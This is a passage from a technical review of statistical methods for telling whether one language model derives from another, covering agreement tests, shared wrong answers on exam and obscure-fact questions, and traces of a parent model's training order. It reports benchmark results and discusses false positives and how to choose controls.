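Qiu and colleagues' method can return more than one ancestor. Its null hypothesis is that every model on the list is equally close to the suspect. The tester shuffles each prompt's matches and mismatches among the models, then measures how far the closest model stands out from the average. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how far a model would stand out by chance. If the closest model in the unshuffled data stands out more than that, the tester moves it to a set of likely ancestors and repeats the procedure with the remaining models, stopping when none stands out.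 In tests with 50 candidates, two of them real ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

Agreement also declined with each generation. Models agreed most with their parents and less with their grandparents, whose agreement rates were harder to tell apart from those of unrelated models. A model built from someone else's fine-tune is therefore harder to connect to the original base model.

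### How accurate the test was

Nikolić and colleagues built two benchmarks from popular models on Hugging Face. Bench-A has ten pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned versions of each. They deliberately included pairs of similar models from Meta, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. Bench-B has 57 pretrained models, 383 descendants of those, and 148 models with no known parent among the 57, all under 1 billion parameters. The uploaders declared the parentage of the models in Bench-A. For Bench-B, Nikolić and colleagues inferred some of the parentage from names, descriptions and similar weights, so a few of the recorded relationships may be wrong.

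The tester had to name the right parent from the whole list:

| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

In their main results, Nikolić and colleagues report 90% to 95% precision and 80% to 90% recall with 3,000 prompts per model. The choice of prompts made little difference, as precision and recall varied by only a few percentage points across five random sets of 1,000 prompts.

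Precision rose to nearly 100% when the tester had one candidate parent to check instead of a whole list, but this may overstate the test's reliability for models trained from scratch. To create the unrelated pairs for Bench-A, Nikolić and colleagues matched each fine-tuned model with a wrong parent but kept its true parent among the comparison models. The wrong parent could therefore pass only by agreeing with the fine-tuned model more than the true parent did. A model trained from scratch has no parent among the comparison models, so this safeguard against a false accusation would be missing.

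Zhang and colleagues later ran a simplified version on models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including merged, quantised and distilled ones. They used 5,000 prompts and ranked pairs of models by agreement, without controls or a significance test. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received the prompts as plain text, but it fell almost to chance when some models received them in a chat format, which a later section covers.

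Their results also show why a separate baseline for each case is useful. With a separate cut-off for each group that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, agreement identified 88% of the models related to a plain pretrained model and 94% of those related to an instruction-tuned one. With a single cut-off for both groups, it identified only 82%. A fixed cut-off doesn't account for the fact that agreement of, say, 50% can be unusual for one model and ordinary for another.

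### Why more prompts lowered precision

Collecting more data normally makes a test more reliable. Here, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall on both benchmarks but lowered precision.

The significance level limits only the chance of concluding that the suspect agrees more with one model than with another when it doesn't. Extra prompts let the tester detect smaller real differences. If a candidate parent agrees with the suspect 45% of the time and the nearest control agrees 43% of the time, then with 1,000 prompts z is 0.9 and the tester concludes nothing. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates, z is 2.8, the p-value is 0.002, and the tester declares the suspect a derivative. The two-point gap may be real, but it could easily come from similar training data. With few prompts, only large gaps are significant, and large gaps usually come from derivation.

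Nikolić and colleagues measured how often the model closest to a suspect is its real parent. With 3,000 prompts, this was true for 93% of the derived models in Bench-A and 89% of those in Bench-B. For the rest, another model agreed with the suspect more than its parent did. More prompts would not correct these cases and would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Because some model on the list always ranks first, a tester with unlimited prompts would name a parent for almost every suspect, including the 148 models in Bench-B that have no known parent.

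The number of controls matters for the same reason. If a candidate parent is unrelated to the suspect and no more likely to resemble it than any of ten controls, it still has a 1 in 11 chance of agreeing with the suspect most, and with enough prompts the test will find its lead significant. The false positive rate could therefore approach 9% even if every p-value is below 0.00001, because the p-values don't account for luck in which models the tester compared. To reduce this risk to 1%, the tester would need 99 controls, each as likely as the candidate to resemble the suspect. Chen and Du's shadow-model test for distillation accounts for this kind of luck directly.

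### What happens with only four controls

Nikolić and colleagues repeated the test with random subsets of the controls, using 3,000 prompts and averaging over 100 runs for each subset size. With four controls, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B. They attribute the difference to how varied the models are. Any four controls give a tolerable baseline for Bench-A because its models are general-purpose, but four random ones are unlikely to include a suitable control for the medical, coding and very small models in Bench-B.

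Much of the collapse in precision may also come from true parents missing from the list of candidates. In the main experiments, the same pretrained models served as both controls and candidate parents. If the candidates were reduced along with the controls, a random four would have included the true parent for only 40% of the suspects in Bench-A and about 7% of the derived models in Bench-B, and the tester could not have been right about any of the others. These percentages are close to the reported precision, so the result probably reflects incomplete lists of candidates as much as poor baselines.

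The risk of a false match is greatest when the suspect's real parent, or the model that most resembles it, isn't in the comparison. Qiu and colleagues tested several methods on lists of candidates that contained no true parent. As the lists grew, the original agreement test wrongly named a parent more often, because they ran it on each candidate in turn and every addition was another chance of a false match. Their own method was less affected, but it still did somewhat worse with longer lists, which were more likely to contain a similar model, such as another from the same family.

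Before accusing anyone, a tester can check the controls by removing the candidate parent and treating each control in turn as the candidate. If the test flags a control that the suspect can't have derived from, the controls are not good enough.

### Choosing prompts on which models disagree

Some services charge a lot for each query or limit how many a customer can send. Nikolić and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set of more informative prompts. The tester draws *k* random prompts and tries them on the candidate parents and controls, which are often free to download. The tester then keeps the prompt that best separates those models, giving extra weight to separating pairs that have agreed most often so far. After repeating these steps until the set is large enough, the tester sends only the chosen prompts to the suspect.

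The effect on agreement between pretrained models in Bench-B was large:

| Pair of models | Random prompts | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium | 64% | 36% | 22% | 16% |
| Two separately trained Pythia 410M models | 62% | 37% | 24% | 15% |
| Average | 33% | 13% | 8% | 6% |

With best-of-64 selection, about 250 prompts gave the same recall on Bench-B as 1,000 random ones. Across both benchmarks, 500 selected prompts performed about as well as 3,000 random ones. In the paired example, 320 of the 1,000 prompts drew the same token from the suspect, the parent and the control, so they didn't help the tester distinguish the models. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree removes most of these, which is why fewer prompts are needed.

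Because each chosen prompt depends on the ones before it, the prompts are no longer independent draws, and the p-values are no longer guaranteed to be valid. This hardly matters for an internal search. For a formal accusation, a tester could choose a pool of prompts in advance and draw from it at random, which would make the p-value valid for prompts of that kind.

Nikolić and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of queries to the candidates and controls by dropping models from the comparison once they fell clearly behind. This worked badly. On Bench-A, it cut the average number of queries per model from 1,000 to 605, but recall fell from 86% to 63%.

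### Models that learned from the same text

The most serious objection to the agreement test is the Pythia result in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Two separately trained models agreed about 80% of the time, which was more often than one of them agreed with its own fine-tune. The paper concludes that the test may have a very high false positive rate for models trained on similar data.

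The experiment's conditions were unfavourable to the test, since both models had seen the prompts in training and none of the ten controls was a Pythia model. But shared training data also affects agreement on ordinary prompts. In Nikolić and colleagues' own results, the two Pythia 410M models in the table above agreed on 62% of newly written sentences, compared with an average of 33%. Choosing better prompts lowered the pair's agreement to 15%, but it also lowered the average to 6%, so the two models went from agreeing about twice as often as average to two and a half times as often.

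Better controls can, in principle, answer the objection. Suppose someone claims that one of the Pythia models derives from the other. The right control is a third model of similar size, trained on the same text from its own random weights. If the suspect model also agrees with the control about 80% of the time, the candidate parent no longer stands out and the claim fails. The Pythia experiment refutes only the use of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the baseline for a pair of models with the same training data.

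A control this strict might also miss true derivatives. The published figures don't settle this, because they only give each model's agreement with one particular Pythia model. To test a fine-tune of that model, the tester would also need to know how often the *fine-tune* agrees with the separately trained twin. Fine-tuning probably lowers a model's agreement with both its parent and the twin, so it would still agree more with the parent. But the gap would be much smaller than the gap between the parent and a Llama model, so the tester would need more prompts and would benefit more from pairing them.

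Suitable controls seldom exist outside research projects like Pythia. When a company trains a large model only once, on private data, there is no second model trained on the same data to use as a control, and making one could cost as much as the original. Other models from the same company are a partial substitute, since they were probably trained on much of the same data.

The accused developer could also name other models trained on the data it claims to have used, and the tester could add those models as controls. The tester would have to check where they came from, because a dishonest developer could name a disguised copy of the candidate parent to raise the baseline.

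More sophisticated statistics don't solve this problem. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, their set will include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But they define the true ancestors as the models with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so a separately trained model counts as an ancestor if it is the closest on the list. They assume that closeness comes from copied weights.

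If no suitable control exists, the tester can at least compare the size of the gap with what shared training data is known to produce. Among the small models in Bench-B, separate training on nearly the same text raised agreement from the average of 33% to 62%. A suspect that agrees with its candidate parent on 60% of similar prompts could therefore be a fine-tune or an independent model trained on much the same data, and a tiny p-value does not distinguish between the two.

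## Comparing wrong answers

Unrelated models most often give the same answer because it is correct. If a candidate parent and a suspect both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, they could have learned it from any of thousands of documents. If both name Sydney, that is slightly stronger evidence of a connection, but the mistake is common enough that both could have picked it up from written text. If both name Wollongong, a much rarer mistake, the match is hard to explain without some connection between the models.

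The strength of a match as evidence can be measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the models are related divided by the probability of a match if they aren't. Suppose a parent model is asked for the capital of Australia, and its relatives repeat its answer 90% of the time, whatever the answer is. If the parent says Canberra and 90% of unrelated models would too, the ratio is 1 and the match is not evidence that the models are related. If instead the parent says Sydney and 30% of unrelated models would too, the ratio is 3. If it says Wollongong and only 1% would too, the ratio is 90.

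Zhang and colleagues point out that scholars who reconstruct the family trees of manuscripts reason the same way. Two copies that share the correct wording could descend from almost any earlier copy, and two scribes can easily make the same obvious slip. But a peculiar error in both copies suggests a common source.

### Mistakes that many models share

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of over 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions that mostly have ten options. For each pair of models, Bradley counted how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Every pair did so more often than random guessing would predict, by at least 3 standard deviations and typically by 13.

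On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option marked wrong, but in six of those cases the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A tester who trusts a faulty answer key will count shared knowledge as a shared error. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same problem in questions about obscure facts. For example, the database behind the questions gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017.

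Other mistakes are real, but people commonly make them too. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions from educational platforms, each answered by at least 50 students. The wrong options to which Llama and Qwen models assigned the highest probability tended to be the ones students chose, and the resemblance was stronger in larger models. Two models can therefore share a misconception because both learned from text by people who had it.

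The wording of an option can also make a model more likely to choose it. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order, and on three of them it chose the same wrong option over 99% of the time. When he removed the question and showed only the options, it still chose particular ones much more often than others.

### How much unrelated models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and checked whether the models' ratings differed from human ratings in the same direction.

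For the multiple-choice questions, the study measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

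Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the others stay the same. The last row below combines their estimates for each model's accuracy and for the interaction between the two accuracies.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Random agreement when both are wrong | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
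| Increase if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | not tested |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Models of similar size also made more similar errors. These characteristics explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. In the résumé ratings too, more accurate models differed from the human ratings in more similar ways.

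Accuracy complicates provenance testing because, on HELM, two accurate models from different companies typically share more mistakes than two average models from the same company. Controls should therefore be about as accurate as the models under test, since weak ones would make the shared mistakes of two strong models look suspicious. One likely reason strong models share more mistakes is that they get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss disproportionately have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

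### Two models with almost identical mistakes

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stand out on HELM for how often their wrong answers matched. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the models.

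Coincidence can't explain only four differences in 3,100 questions, even for the pair with the highest agreement of the 2,485 that HELM's 71 models form. High accuracy can't explain it either, since by the regression's estimates two models one standard deviation above average would agree on about 74%. Even two Llama models known to be related, a vision model and a text model, agreed on only 97%.

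Several kinds of connection could explain this figure. Both names may have led to the same model, one model may be a very light modification of the other, or someone may have recorded one model's answers under both names. Further training usually changes more than four answers in 3,100, so I think the same model or a mix-up in the data is more likely than an ordinary fine-tune.

The figure also doesn't show which model came first, or whether anyone did anything wrong, since one company may have had the other's permission. Someone with access to both services could narrow down the explanations for the near-perfect agreement by sending them new questions. If the agreement disappeared, the leaderboard's records would be the likely cause.

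### Choosing the most informative mistakes

Models answer many ordinary exam questions correctly or make common mistakes on them, so a tester can do better by choosing the questions. Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, selects questions on which the candidate parent makes a firm and unusual mistake. It starts with 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

Stemma asks the parent each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once beside each letter, because some models favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that, apart from overall skill, letter preference was the largest source of patterns in which questions 24 models got right. Most of this effect came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

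Here is an invented example. The question is which of four capitals is furthest north, and the correct answer is Helsinki.

| A | B | C | D | Parent's choice | Choice of a model that always answers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Helsinki | Stockholm | Tallinn | Oslo | Helsinki |
| Tallinn | Oslo | Helsinki | Stockholm | Oslo | Oslo |
| Stockholm | Tallinn | Oslo | Helsinki | Oslo | Tallinn |
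| Helsinki | Stockholm | Tallinn | Oslo | Helsinki | Stockholm |

The parent chose Oslo three times out of four, so Stemma records Oslo as the parent's answer. The model that always answers B chose Oslo once. On any question, that model would match the recorded answer a quarter of the time, so a letter preference alone can't make a suspect look related.

A question has to pass three checks besides having a wrong recorded answer:

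- **Stability:** the parent must choose the same wrong option in at least three of the four rotations.
- **Margin:** the parent must prefer that option to the best alternative on average. The margin is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so 60% for Oslo and 20% for Helsinki gives ln 3, or about 1.1. If two options are nearly tied, a little fine-tuning could reverse them.
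- **Rarity:** an unrelated "background" model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must choose that option in no more than one rotation.

Stemma then ranks the surviving questions, rewarding a large margin and penalising matches with the background model, and keeps the top 40. The tester asks the suspect each question in all four rotations. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's recorded mistakes, and an answer that names no valid option counts as a mismatch.

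To illustrate the effect of selection, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its own instruction-tuned version and with Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated:

| Questions | Matches with the instruction-tuned version | Matches with Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 random ones | 32 | 21 |
| 40 selected by Stemma | 39 | 10 |

On the random questions, the related model's match rate is only about one and a half times the unrelated model's. On the selected ones it is almost four times as high, and the unrelated model does no better than guessing among four options. This is a single example, but Zhang and colleagues also measured what each stage of selection contributed across their full benchmark of 770 pairs:

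| How they chose the 40 questions | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14% |
| At random from those the parent got wrong | 0.844 | 44% |
| At random from those that passed every check | 0.948 | 67% |
| Highest-ranked of those that passed | 0.967 | 88% |

Restricting the test to the parent's mistakes tripled the share of relatives it found at the strict cut-off, and choosing the right mistakes doubled that share again. When two sets of common-sense questions replaced MMLU, this doubled share fell to 71% and 58%, perhaps because such questions often have more than one defensible answer.

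A single background model worked almost as well as three for judging rarity, even though a mistake that Phi avoids may be common in other models. Replacing Phi with a Yi or Gemma model hardly changed the results, and using all three raised the true positive rate only from 88% to 90%. The tester still can't use the background model as a control afterwards. Stemma chose the questions partly because that model disagreed with the parent on them, so its low match rate isn't evidence of how often other unrelated models will match the parent.

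### Error patterns and obscure facts

*ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a suspect model's mistakes to assign it to a family of models instead of comparing it with one parent. The method learns each family's characteristic errors from known members. It assigned 85% of 27 base models to the right family when the model being tested was excluded from those it learned from, and it traced 34 fine-tuned, pruned and merged models. Family membership is a weaker finding than derivation because a company may train successive models in the same family from scratch.

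Questions without listed options can be more revealing, because there are many more ways to be wrong. If two models don't know when a bridge opened, they could guess any of a hundred or more plausible years. Li asked 201 models 400 questions about obscure facts, such as founding years and the specialisms of little-known computer scientists. For each pair of models, he took the questions that both got wrong, excluding refusals, and counted how often they gave the *same* wrong answer.

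Among pairs of models from different companies with at least ten shared failures, the median rate of identical wrong answers was zero. Models that appear to share weights gave the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time. Li treats a rate of 30% or more, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign of the same underlying weights, and 10% to 30% as a sign of further training or distillation from a common ancestor. He treats models with a rate below 10% as separately trained.

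Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 89% of the questions they both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update to the earlier model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash did so on 2%, which suggests separate training despite the similar names. But the Claude figure comes from nine questions. Models that refuse to answer when unsure leave few wrong answers to compare, and outsiders can't check most of these relationships.

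The cut-offs also flag some unexpected pairs. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max 36% to 50% of the time. It is very unlikely to have started from the weights of all four, and Li thinks its developer trained it heavily on text from a mixture of models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also passed the 30% mark, with about 8 matches in 21 shared failures, but Li compared roughly 14,000 pairs from different companies and doesn't think this match rules out an innocent explanation. Even a rare shared mistake can therefore come from distillation or a common source of training text.

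A useful question is obscure enough that other models may answer it differently, but not so obscure that the reference model gives inconsistent answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tested this using four models and numerical facts such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. On common facts, other models gave the same answer as the reference model 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. Between these extremes, at what they call the knowledge boundary, the reference model repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time and other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time.

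Fang and colleagues use these boundary questions to check whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. Their test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money or effort, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. As with other equality tests, a model that fails may still derive from the advertised one.

### How far 40 questions can go

Suppose a tester has 40 selected questions, and that relatives match the parent's mistake on 90% of them and unrelated models on 30%. Each match multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. With *m* matches, the ratio is

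3^*m* / 7^(40 − *m*).

With 25 matches the ratio is about 0.18, so the result is more than five times as likely from an unrelated model as from a relative. With 30 matches the ratio is about 730,000, which favours a relative. Turning one mismatch into a match multiplies the ratio by 21, so five more matches multiply it by about four million.

Like a p-value, the ratio doesn't give the odds that the suspect is related. If those odds were 1,000 to 1 against before the test, a ratio of 730,000 would make them 730 to 1 in favour.

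Such a large difference from five answers should raise suspicion. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, given whether the suspect is related, its answer to one question carries no information about its answer to another. Suppose instead that the questions come in eight groups of five, and that each group depends on a single gap in the parent's knowledge, so that a suspect matches on all five or none. The tester then has eight observations instead of 40. Thirty matches are six matching groups and two mismatching ones, so the ratio is 3⁶/7² ≈ 15.

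Dependence can also arise because some unrelated models resemble the parent more than others do. Suppose nine in ten unrelated models match on 25% of the questions, while one in ten had similar training data and matches on 75%. The average is still 30%. But a suspect that matches on the first 20 questions is probably one of the similar models, and will probably match on many of the rest. The table shows how the likelihood ratio changes, and adds a case in which the questions are independent but the tester has underestimated how often unrelated models match:

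| Assumption | 25 matches | 30 matches | 35 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent questions, unrelated models match on 30% | 0.18 | 730,000 | 3 trillion |
| Eight groups of five identical results | 0.71 | 15 | 310 |
| One unrelated model in ten matches on 75%, the rest on 25% | 0.001 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Independent questions, unrelated models match on 50% | 0.00008 | 4.7 | 280,000 |

With 30 matches, the evidence ranges from overwhelmingly supporting derivation to slightly favouring the accused developer, even though the average match rate for unrelated models is 30% in each of the first three rows. Under the original assumptions, 30 matches would be unlikely whether or not the models were related. A related model would get that few only about once in 200 tests, and an unrelated model would get that many less than once in 100 million. The calculation shows only which of these two explanations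 fits better, and the suspect may be something else, such as a model trained separately on much the same data.

A tester can remove some kinds of dependence between answers. Ali found no detectable tendency for one model to get particular questions right or wrong together when the model drew each answer independently. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali measured whether answers were right, not which wrong answer a model chose, but sending each question separately with a fresh seed is still sensible. Fang and colleagues put ten questions in each request and acknowledge that the shared context can affect several answers at once. In a version of their test for resellers that substitute another model for only some of the traffic, they count each request as one observation.

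Stemma's four rotations need the same care. They give 160 answers, but the method selects questions that the parent answers the same way under rotation, so a relative's four answers to one question will mostly repeat each other. Treating them as 160 independent observations would turn a ratio of 730,000 into one of about 3 × 10²³.

Separate requests won't help with the differences between unrelated models, which come from the models themselves. To measure those differences, the tester has to ask the same 40 questions of many unrelated models that played no part in selecting the questions, and count the matches the closest ones get.

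## Looking for traces of the parent's training order

Tests based on agreement or shared mistakes depend on an estimate of how closely unrelated models resemble the candidate parent. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues avoid that estimate by looking for traces of the random order in which the developer arranged the parent's training text.

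When a model trains on a document, it gets better at predicting that document, then loses most of the improvement as it trains on other text. By the end of training, it usually predicts documents it saw recently slightly better than equally difficult ones it saw much earlier. A descendant starts from the parent's weights, so it should show the same pattern. "Palimpsestic" in the title refers to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain.

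### Why a random shuffle gives an exact p-value

To test the null hypothesis that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run, the tester needs a sample of documents from the parent's training data and each document's position in the training order. The test assumes the developer shuffled the documents, so every order was equally likely.

This assumption can fail because developers sometimes order their data deliberately. If a developer saves clean textbook prose for the end, the late documents will be easier for every language model to predict, and a suspect model trained independently will appear to show traces of the parent's order. Developers who train in phases usually shuffle the data within each phase, so the tester can use the order within a single phase.

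The tester first calculates a score for how closely the suspect's predictions follow the real order. The tester then shuffles the list of positions, say 999 times, and calculates the score for each shuffle. If the suspect is independent of the training run, nothing about it favours the real order over the other 999. The real order's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. With *m* shuffles,

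*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real order) / (*m* + 1).

The proof makes no assumption about the suspect's architecture or training data, or about how difficult the documents are. Chen and Du's shadow-model test uses a formula of the same form, but it requires training another model for each comparison, whereas this test only requires shuffling a list.

### An example with five documents

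The test's score is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* documents, with *dᵢ* the difference between document *i*'s two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In this invented example, the suspect and an unrelated reference model each score five documents from the parent's training data. The scores are average log-probabilities per token, so a score closer to zero means the model predicted the document better.

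| Position in training | Document | Suspect | Reference | Suspect minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal notice | −1.49 | −1.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Poem | −3.78 | −3.80 | 0.02 |
| 3 | News report | −2.35 | −2.40 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Chemistry abstract | −3.06 | −3.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Forum post | −2.83 | −2.90 | 0.07 |

The suspect's numbers alone rank the documents 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 from least to most predictable. The squared differences between rank and position add up to 26, so ρ is −0.3. Of the 120 possible orders of five documents, 89 score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.74. The ranking mostly reflects that legal notices are easier to predict than poems.

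Subtracting the reference model's numbers removes most of this difference in difficulty. The last column ranks the documents 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, which gives a ρ of 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders give a ρ at least that high, so the p-value is 0.04.

Real tests use far more documents, so the tester can skip the shuffling and treat ρ multiplied by √*n* as a z-score. A correlation of 0.02 across 100,000 documents gives a z of 6.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 when they tested each model on its own training data. With a correlation of 0.001, the tester would need nearly 10 million documents to reach a p-value of 0.001.

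### Choosing a reference model

The best reference models are similar in ability to the suspect and trained on nearly the same text in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model against its own training order, using 20 million tokens and a range of references:

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.001 |
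| Pythia 1.4B | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia 6.9B, trained separately on the version with duplicates | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

An unsuitable reference makes the test less sensitive, but it does not make an independent suspect look derived, because the parent's shuffle influenced neither model. In the agreement test, by contrast, unsuitable controls can lead directly to a false accusation. The reference must be independent of the parent's training run, because a reference derived from the parent would carry the same trace, and subtracting its numbers would hide the trace in the suspect.

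### Results on 41 models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models built from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's model family, which also has public training data. Developers had fine-tuned these models on instructions or human preferences, and made some by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 34 of the 41 models. The paper's abstract mentions six exceptions, but its tables show seven.

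Four of the seven still had p-values below 0.00002, which is strong evidence by most standards. The test found no clear trace in the other three, which had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. All three were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, and all had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their average loss on pretraining data was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. A loss of 3 means giving the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 20, and a loss of 5.6 means 1 in 270.

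Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection but lost much of their quality in the process. This may overstate the loss, because one of the three is a finance model and the other two were tuned to follow instructions. A model can get worse at continuing random web pages and still do its intended job well.

The test produced no obvious false alarms. Six models trained on neither of the two Pythia orders, including Llama 3 8B and a Pythia model with a different random seed, had p-values above 0.1. The paper's tables also contain 39 tests of correctly labelled Pythia models and fine-tunes against the order of the *other* Pythia dataset. Two of these have p-values below 0.05, about the number expected by chance.

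The paper gives conflicting figures for the amount of text behind these results. Its main text says 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, while an appendix says 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and 1 million such sequences for OLMo, except for one OLMo version with 5 million. The appendix is almost certainly right about Pythia, because the p-value for Pythia 12B was about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Reaching that would take a correlation of about 0.65 with 100,000 tokens, far above the reported range, but only 0.09 with 100,000 sequences. The Pythia tests therefore used about 6.4 million tokens each, and the OLMo tests at least 64 million.

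### A mislabelled model and a shared order

The test exposed an apparent error in Pythia's records. Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model was trained on the version of the dataset without duplicates. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 against the order of that version, but about 10⁻⁶⁰ against the order of the version with duplicates, so the model on Hugging Face was probably trained on the version with duplicates.

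Pythia also shows that a tiny p-value does not prove that one model derives from another. Its developers used the same training order for models of every size, so a test using the order of the dataset with duplicates flags the 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models alike, although none of them derives from another. The test links a suspect to a particular shuffle, which identifies a single parent only if the developer used that shuffle for just one model. If a developer publishes its training order, the test would also flag a model that someone else trained from scratch on the same data in that order.

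### How long the trace lasts

The trace can survive a great deal of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues treated a Pythia 6.9B checkpoint from step 140,000 as a descendant of the checkpoint from step 70,000, and tested it only on text used in training before step 70,000. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁶. The trace was weaker in smaller models.

They also tested two OLMo models that had trained on their data once and then continued on a reshuffled copy. After another 544 billion tokens, the first model's predictions still followed the original order, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. After another 2.3 trillion tokens, the second model's p-value was below 10⁻⁴, though this test took 256 million tokens of queries. Llemma, the mathematics model built from Llama 2, was also trained on hundreds of billions of further tokens, so a test like this might still work on such a model if Meta disclosed Llama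 2's training order. But both OLMo models continued on text they had already been trained on, and training on entirely different text might erase traces of the order faster.

The trace depends on recent text being easier to predict, which is not always true. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with thousands of extra documents inserted at known points. Documents inserted early in this phase were as easy to detect at the end as nearly all the later ones.

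The learning rate explains this. It controls how much each training step changes the weights, and it falls to zero during this phase. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps initially raised the model's average log-probability on them by 0.084 per token, and 21% of that gain remained at the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 initially raised it by only 0.022, but 82% of that gain remained, so the final gain was about 0.018 in both cases.

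If the two effects cancel like this, the test may miss a real descendant, but the cancellation won't lead to a false accusation. The tester can reduce the problem by studying the parent first. The permutation argument works for any score the tester fixes before looking at the suspect, so if the parent memorised text from the middle of training best, the tester can look for that pattern instead.

Banaei and colleagues also put their model through the full process that turns OLMo 2 1B into a chat model. On average, 89% of the effect of training on a document remained afterwards. This helps explain why Kuditipudi and colleagues could trace so many fine-tuned models.

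### Services that return only text

The test as described needs the probability that the suspect assigns to each token of a training document. If a service returns only text, the tester can send the first 16 tokens of a training sequence and check whether the suspect's next token matches the original. Repeating this gives a rough estimate of the probability. Even one attempt per sequence can be enough, because the errors average out over millions of sequences.

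Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on an unmodified OLMo 7B model with 3 million sequences:

| Attempts per sequence | Rank correlation with true log-probabilities | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.0000006 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.000006 |

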